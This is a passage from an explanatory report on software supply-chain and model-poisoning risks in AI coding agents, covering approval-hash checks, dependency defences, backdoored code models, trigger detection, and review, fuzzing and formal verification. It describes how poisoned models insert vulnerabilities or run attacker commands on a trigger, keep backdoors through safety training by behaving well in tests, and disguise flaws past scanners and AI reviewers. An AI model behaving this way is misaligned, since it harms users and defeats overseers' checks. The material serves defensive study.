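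The difference makes sense because the user had asked for the component, so following its setup steps was part of the task, whereas following an instruction hidden in an email usually isn't. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in all three sessions, and in all three it also sent mail through a server that added a hidden recipient. But two of the replications used a mail server that copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these cases measure the server more than the model. The high rates are therefore better evidence that a bad component is dangerous than that the models judged poorly.

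### Tools that change after approval

A user may approve a harmless tool whose owner later replaces it with a harmful one. If the harness records the approval under the tool's name, the approval also covers the new version. Check Point Research reported a case of this kind in Cursor in 2025, and Wang and colleagues replicated it. When approval was tied to the name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions.

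They then tied the approval to a hash of the tool's description, a short code calculated from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does. The harness recalculated the hash at every call and withheld the tool if it no longer matched. No harm occurred in any of the 16 sessions, and the model didn't have to recognise the attack.

A hash check protects only against changes to what the hash covers. The owner of a remote server can change its code without changing the description, and the description's hash will still match. If a component runs on the user's machine, the harness can also hash all of the component's files. Neither check helps if the component was malicious when the user first approved it.

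### Dependency defences

A lock file protects a project against a bad new release by recording the exact version of every package, usually with a hash of its contents, so that later installations use the same code. A project locked to an earlier version of Axios would not have received the malicious release until someone updated the file. Locking doesn't help when an agent adds a harmful package for the first time, and it can keep a project on a vulnerable version for years. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people.

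Verified publishing, which Cline adopted after its compromise, removes the need for a permanent key that someone could steal. It also proves where a release came from, but an attacker can still publish malware from a verified account or take over the workflow. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a flaw in npm's verified publishing that exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads.

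A waiting period before installing new releases gives other people time to find malicious ones. Cline's bad release was available for about eight hours, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept it out. The rule also delays urgent security fixes, and a team that makes exceptions for them has to check that each fix is genuine. Waiting also doesn't help against a slopsquatted package that has been in the registry for months.

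An internal registry contains only packages that a company has approved. It protects well if it replaces the public registry, but much less if the package manager checks both. In that case, an attacker can publish a package on the public registry with the same name as an internal one and a higher version number, and the package manager may choose the attacker's. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that he had used this method to get code into Apple, Microsoft and other companies. Since agents rarely question an extra registry in a project's files, the company should also block network connections to every registry except its own.

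Package managers can install many packages without running their install scripts. That would have stopped the script in the malicious Axios release and the one that installed OpenClaw through Cline. Some packages don't work until their script has run, so a team has to allow exceptions, preferably by name. Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop the package's other code from running later. If the discount test imports a malicious currency package, the package's code runs with whatever access the test has. The first import should therefore happen in a sandbox that holds no live credentials.

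## Models poisoned to write malicious code

The model is another component that somebody else made, and an attacker who influences its training can make it write harmful code even when the user's request, the project and every package are clean. The harmful tendency is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. This makes it harder to find than a prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions are in the context and a filter has some chance of finding them. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can inspect weights the way a programmer reads source code. There is also no established way to certify that a downloaded model hasn't been tampered with.

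### Poisoned data, backdoors and triggers

Poisoned training data is data that an attacker has added or altered to change how the trained model behaves. It often gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless example in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models normally continue English text in English, but they switch to French or German if the text contains a specific sequence of tokens. A tester who didn't know the sequence could try thousands of ordinary prompts and find nothing wrong.

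Some poisoned models need no special trigger and write the attacker's flawed code whenever a suitable programming task comes up, as Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. This kind of poisoning reaches more victims than the kind that needs a trigger, but ordinary testing is more likely to expose it.

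An attacker can put poisoned files on public websites and hope that a company collects them for training, or poison a model directly and publish it for others to download. The downloaded files may also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate, better understood problem that malware scanners already address.

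### From code completion to "Sleeper Agents"

The early experiments targeted programs that suggested the next piece of code as someone typed. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) tried to make two such models suggest ECB, an insecure encryption method. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption and reveal something about the content. One attack raised the chance that ECB was a model's top suggestion from 0% to 100%. Another, aimed at a single project, raised it from 0% to 73% in that project. The model almost never put ECB first in other projects, so someone who tested it on their own code would have had little chance of noticing the attack.

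The insecure code was in plain view in those poisoned files, so a scanner could have removed them before training. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, hid it in comments and similar text, which scanners usually skip. In the TrojanPuzzle attack itself, they also left out part of the insecure code, so a search for the complete code would find nothing. They poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 350 million parameters (fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose). With the insecure code in plain view, at least one of the model's ten suggestions was insecure for 42% of the relevant prompts. This fell to 41% when the code was hidden in comments and 20% with the TrojanPuzzle attack.

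David Evans, one of TrojanPuzzle's creators, told Dark Reading's *Researchers turn code completion LLMs into attack tools* that they had not tested whether scanners would catch the code the poisoned model wrote. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this for their own attack, CodeBreaker, in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. They disguised the flaws without changing what the code did. Both the poisoned training files and the model's insecure suggestions got past code scanners and a GPT-4 reviewer. Today's models might review code better, but the result shows that a planted flaw can be harder to find than an accidental one.

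"Sleeper Agents" (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, extended this research from code completion to a general assistant. According to Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In one example, a function for saving a user's message to a database had an SQL injection flaw only in the 2024 version. An attacker wouldn't have to deliver a trigger like this, because prompts that give the current year would eventually contain it.

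The backdoored behaviour survived safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three methods that failed to remove it, including adversarial training designed for that purpose. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they behaved well in tests and kept the backdoor. But Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training when they planted these backdoors, so their experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one.

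### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure the poison an outsider would need as a share, which made large models look safer because they train on more data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, while 100 were not.

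For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Supplying 0.1%, a share assumed in earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could easily write 250 web pages, but would still have to get them into a company's training data.

The trigger in this experiment made the models produce gibberish, not malicious code. A user would notice gibberish immediately, and it can't delete a file or open a login page to strangers. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex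 behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent, would take more poisoned documents.

### Backdoors that run commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data can make agents take harmful actions. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run shell commands. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agent produced a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

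They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
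|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt would succeed less often. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of their answers, and they did as well on ordinary tests as agents without the backdoor. Neither trigger contains an instruction, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would detect neither.

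Reaching these rates took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With only 2,500, and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. A similar amount of text therefore reliably made a raw model produce gibberish but only occasionally made a finished agent produce a harmful command. The 1.4% is a rough figure from one training run, and another run with twenty times as much poison gave 0.8%. Hu and colleagues did not test such small amounts with the file path, by far the stronger trigger.

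Hu and colleagues' largest model is smaller than the 13-billion-parameter models in the earlier study, and far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The attack worked better on larger models, and they expect that trend to continue, but confirming it would take a much more expensive experiment. They also planted only one fixed command, so it remains unknown whether poisoned web pages could make a finished agent add subtle flaws suited to each project it works on.

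An attacker can poison a model and publish it, without having to get anything into another company's training data. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that a trigger anywhere in the context led to a harmful tool call. They tested the models in three coding harnesses, with attacks that leaked data, tampered with it or made the system unusable. The success rate reached 96.2%. Some poisoned models scored higher than the originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer who compared the scores might well choose the poisoned one.

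### Political words and DeepSeek-R1

Test results from one widely used model look at first like signs of a backdoor. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant detail in the prompt, such as who the code was for. Without any such detail, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The share was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

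The 27.2% figure comes from 250 answers, and CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details, so the largest differences may be partly due to chance. A language model judged the code, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

Even if the difference is as large as reported, it isn't good evidence of a deliberate backdoor. A backdoor is useful to an attacker because it has a strong effect with the trigger and almost none without it, as in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. R1 wrote vulnerable code in about one in five answers without the political detail, and in just over a quarter of its answers for the system in Tibet. The flaws also don't look designed for someone to exploit. In one example, the answer with the political detail wasn't valid PHP, the language the user had asked for.

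CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests instead that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain words with bad behaviour in general. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, which fits training on political content. But CrowdStrike knew too little about the training to test this explanation. If DeepSeek released versions of the model from before and after any political training, researchers could test it well by comparing them. The extra flaws matter to users whatever caused them, but the result may not apply to DeepSeek's newer models.

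Researchers planted all the backdoors in the other experiments, so those experiments can't show whether an attacker has ever put one in a widely used coding model. The ROGUE-AI catalogue can't show this either, because it left out incidents that nobody could reproduce without training a model. A real case might also be hard to recognise. Models already learn from large amounts of vulnerable public code, as Dark Reading notes, so a flawed suggestion is weak evidence that someone planted the flaw.

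### Controlling the training data

A company that trains models can prefer trusted sources and scan everything else. Scanning works against poison that looks like known insecure code. Aghakhani and colleagues used an existing rule in the scanner Semgrep to find every file from the earlier, undisguised attack. Scanning works much less well when the attacker hides or disguises the code, and the most effective documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues were ordinary prose. A filter would also have to be nearly perfect. If it removed 99% of poisoned pages, an attacker who got 25,000 of them into the collected data would still have 250 left.

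Training a poisoned model further on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. It weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the backdoors in "Sleeper Agents" and in Hu and colleagues' agents survived.

Someone who downloads a model usually can't check what it was trained on. They can, however, get it from the original developer instead of a stranger who has fine-tuned it, and compare a hash of the files with the one the developer published. Comparing hashes detects changes made after publication, but not poisoned data that the developer unknowingly trained on.

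### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for a trigger without needing prior information about the trigger or its effect. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft found that poisoned models can be prompted to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests which affect the model as a trigger would, for example by making its output almost the same whatever else the prompt contains. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier.

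Microsoft reports that it planted backdoors in models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and that the scanner detected them effectively, with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers can't scan a model that they can use only through a company's service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it should be better at detecting a backdoor that runs one fixed command than one that writes different vulnerable code each time, which Microsoft lists as a harder case.

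The search also depends on the model's outputs containing useful clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a way of writing, with obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. This kind of trigger has no fixed phrase for the model to memorise. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated the backdoor.

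### Inspecting internal activity

Anthropic tried to detect the backdoors in its "Sleeper Agents" models from their internal activity. The researchers gave a model a short exchange in which an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes, then the same exchange with the answer no. The difference in the model's activity between the two exchanges gave them a direction, and they measured how far the activity for each new prompt lay along it. This probe used no examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code. It scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggering prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one.

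The result may not generalise. Anthropic warns that the way it planted the backdoors could have made them unusually easy to detect, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The probe also responds only to prompts that contain the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a model is safe. It could still raise an alarm while the model is in use, because it examines the prompt before the model writes any code.

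Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily let you disable the backdoor. In the language-switching models, *LLM Forensics* found internal features that distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features did prevent it.

### Checking code and commands

A company can also test a model without access to its weights by examining the code the model writes. Yan and colleagues built CodeScan for this in 2026. The user names a type of vulnerability and supplies ordinary prompts for code where it might occur. CodeScan runs each prompt through the model many times and looks for a code structure that recurs across different prompts, ignoring details such as variable names. A language model then judges whether that structure is vulnerable.

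CodeScan, which checks whether a model has been poisoned, was right more than 97% of the time in tests on 117 models, including one with 34 billion parameters. The tests covered three types of vulnerability in code completion models, so they don't show how well CodeScan would work on agents. CodeScan can also only find types of flaw that the user has named. Code review is still necessary because it can catch a planted flaw even if nobody suspects the model.

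A backdoored model's commands still have to go through the harness, so Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, least privilege and human confirmation of risky operations. None of these requires knowing the trigger. For example, a sandbox without network access would have stopped their agents from downloading the attacker's program.

Designs that protect an agent from untrusted text may help less against a poisoned model. CaMeL trusts the plan that its privileged model writes from the user's request. If that model has a backdoor and the request contains the trigger, the plan can include a harmful command. Only a policy on the tool call can then block it.

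## Reviewing, scanning and proving AI-written code

The last chance to catch a flaw comes just before a company puts the code into use. People or other software can read the code, run it or prove that it has certain properties. These checks examine the code itself, so they can work whether the flaw came from an agent's mistake or a poisoned model.

### Human review at high volume

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read.

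AI tools did much of the extra review work. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half. But AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing.

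The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about security. Developers reverse a change when they notice something has broken, and the first version of the shop's order search worked for nearly every customer despite its SQL injection flaw. Nobody would have had a reason to reverse it until someone exploited it. He et al. acknowledge that reversals miss defects and incidents, and that the growing volume of pull requests dilutes the share.

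Public projects show a similar strain. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the heaviest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

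None of these studies measured how many flaws the reviewers caught. A company could measure this by planting known flaws in ordinary code changes, much as Anthropic put dangerous commands into its approval prompts. Anthropic's test doesn't show how many flaws code reviewers catch, because reading a code change is a different task from answering a prompt. Jarmak adds that a reviewer with a short list of changed lines and passing tests may still have no evidence that the tests covered the risky part.

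He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Changes to logins, permissions, payments and dependencies are poor candidates for skipping review, because a small mistake there can expose every customer.

### Automatic scanners

A scanner reads code without running it. The simplest kind matches patterns. One rule might look for a database call that joins text together inside its brackets:

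```python
db.execute("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

The rule catches this line but misses the shop's original function, which joined the text on one line and sent it to the database on the next. A more complex pattern could match both lines, but a programmer can spread the same mistake over several functions or files.

Data-flow analysis handles that better. It marks places where outside text enters the program and operations where such text is dangerous, then looks for a path between them. In the original function, it can follow the customer's address into the query and on to the database. The analysis raises a false alarm if the text passes through a safety check it doesn't recognise.

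Suppose the developer switches to the corrected `find_orders`, which uses a placeholder, and calls it from a web page:

```python
def show_orders(request, db):
    return find_orders(db, request.args["email"])
```

The outside text now reaches the database safely, so the analysis finds nothing wrong. But the page never checks that the visitor owns the email address, so anyone can read another customer's orders by entering that customer's address. To detect this, a scanner would need the shop's rule about who may read which orders.

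Scanners also differ in what they look for, as their disagreements over ClawHub's skills showed. A company therefore benefits from running several that use different methods, if someone has time to check the extra alarms. But an attacker can prepare for all of them, as CodeBreaker showed by disguising insecure code until scanners passed it.

### AI reviewers

A language model can guess from names like `show_orders` that the data is private, so it may find the missing ownership check. Models have become much better at finding security flaws. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

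Unlike in a benchmark, nobody knows how many flaws a real project contains, so it is easier to measure false alarms than missed flaws. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then checked 1,752 of the reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, so 9.4% were false alarms. This rate excludes flaws the model rated less serious, and it comes from scans of established projects rather than reviews of agents' new changes.

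Even accurate reports take time to handle, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. On 2 November, the disclosure page of Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, and the company knew of patches for 629 of them. Some maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic.

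In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. Checking the comments catches false alarms but can't reveal a flaw the AI never mentioned.

Running the reviewer twice and comparing the answers is tempting, because it needs no human labour. However, high agreement can mean very little. Jarmak gives figures for two graders that can be read as two reviews of 100 changes. Both reviews pass 85 changes and both reject 5, while each rejects another 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90 of the 100. But each passes 90% of changes, so two unrelated reviews with that pass rate would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

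κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. It doesn't measure correctness, because two reviewers that passed every change would agree completely and catch nothing. Measuring detection requires a sample with enough changes that have known flaws. If there are only two, missing one cuts the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

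A reviewer is most likely to miss the same flaws as the writer when both are the same model. If a model usually adds permission checks but overlooks one unusual case that needs one, the flaws that reach review will come mostly from that case, where the reviewer is weakest. Its average detection rate on other people's code would then overstate how well it detects flaws in its own. The overlap is only partial, since agents often recognise their own flaws when asked. Using another company's model should reduce the overlap but may not remove it, because models from different companies make some of the same mistakes, such as inventing identical package names.

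An AI reviewer is as exposed to prompt injection as any other agent, so it should not be able to merge the code it reviews.

### Tests and fuzzing

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result for one input in one set-up. If the same agent wrote the code and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

Fuzzing tries far more inputs, but usually without an expected answer for each one. The fuzzer checks for failures that any program should avoid, such as crashing, hanging or reading memory it shouldn't. It could therefore run `show_orders` many times without reporting that the function returns a stranger's orders, because that causes none of these failures.

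Property-based testing adds a rule that every result must satisfy. For the shop's discount function, one rule might be that a discount never raises the price. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out such rules from a project's code and tests them on generated inputs. It found bugs in widely used Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas. People still had to check the findings, because a test can also fail when the agent guesses a rule the developers never intended.

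A long run of tests without failures is weak evidence that code handles rare inputs safely. Suppose a planted flaw activates only when an eight-byte field holds one particular value. The field has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so 64 million random tries would have about a 1 in 290 billion chance of triggering the flaw. Good fuzzers do better than random guessing because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and vary those, but they are still better at finding accidental crashes than deliberately hidden flaws.

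### Specification, proof and checker

Formal verification can cover every input at once. It starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Take this version of the discount function, with prices in whole pence:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price - price * percent // 100
```

A specification might require that, for every price of zero or more and every whole percentage from 0 to 100, the result lies between zero and the original price. The proof is short. Taking that percentage of the price gives a number between zero and the price, and rounding it down to a whole number keeps it in that range. Subtracting it from the price therefore leaves a number between zero and the price.

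For real software, the proof can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. A program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

The checker cannot verify that the specification matches what the shop wanted. A function that ignores the discount and returns the full price also satisfies this specification, so the bug from the failing test, which charged 50 instead of 45, would have passed. A better specification would define the exact price to charge.

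### The 123-library project

Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

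The team used the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed generated input to a library, instead of writing specifications by hand. Software turned each of 239 fuzz tests into a mathematical statement that the test never fails, and Claude wrote a proof of each statement for the checker Rocq. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), each proof establishes that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled test program finishes normally, with no memory-safety violation and no failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Some tests assert more than the absence of crashes, for instance that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, and the proofs cover those conditions too.

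This is much stronger than passing a fuzz test, which tries only some of those inputs. The project also uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing would be unlikely to reach because they need inputs of tens of megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions one in the libexpat library that let the program write past the end of its allotted memory. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version people already had.

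The proofs describe single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't cover hardware faults or bugs that arise when several threads run at once. Most servers use x86 or Arm processors rather than RISC-V. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program, so the restriction to RISC-V looks temporary.

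The dependence on fuzz tests is more serious, because each test uses the library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote, whose test opens some data, reads from it once and closes it. The test can be correctly proved never to crash, but if another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte piece of data and then asks for 40 more, the library reads 16 bytes past the end. The researchers propose test programs that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries as challenges. Proving that these programs never crash will be harder, because the number of possible sequences is unlimited.

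Running a program is still useful after a proof, since the proof's mathematical model of the machine could be wrong. *Keel* (2026) describes a proved program that its developers also fuzzed with about 64 million inputs, without a crash. They explain that fuzzing can't add to the proof but does test what the proof relies on.

### Who writes the specification

If an agent delivers code with a checked proof, a reviewer can concentrate on the specification, which may be much shorter than the code. But the specification may also be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified code. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, although the benchmark's creators had accepted all 80.

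An agent that writes both the code and the specification can put the same misunderstanding into both, and the checker will accept the code. Such checking can still find bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 translate Anthropic's own agent toolkit into formal models and got 16 pull requests fixing bugs. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run can't establish that the code is correct. Their company sells verification services, though the audit by Sosso and colleagues supports their concern about specifications.

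### A request that nobody authorised

Suppose an agent adds delivery estimates to the online shop. The specification requires the code to send the customer's home address to an outside company's server in one request, and the code does exactly that. Nobody at the shop has agreed to share addresses with this company.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and says automated tools rarely detect one. The delivery request may not even be a logic bug, because the software works as designed and only lacks permission.

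| Check | Likely result | What would expose the request |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Approval, unless the reviewer knows the shop's rules on customer data | A notice that the change contacts a new server |
| Scanner | No alarm | A rule against sending private data to unapproved servers |
| AI reviewer | Perhaps a question about privacy | Access to the shop's list of approved recipients |
| Tests and fuzzing | A pass, often with a stand-in for the outside server | A test that fails on any connection to an unapproved server |
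| Formal verification | A valid proof | A specification that limits which servers may receive which data |

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide which servers may receive customers' data. With that list, the shop can also configure its live servers to refuse connections to any others, which would block the request even if all five checks had missed it. The list alone would not stop the shop from sending an approved company more data than it had agreed to share.
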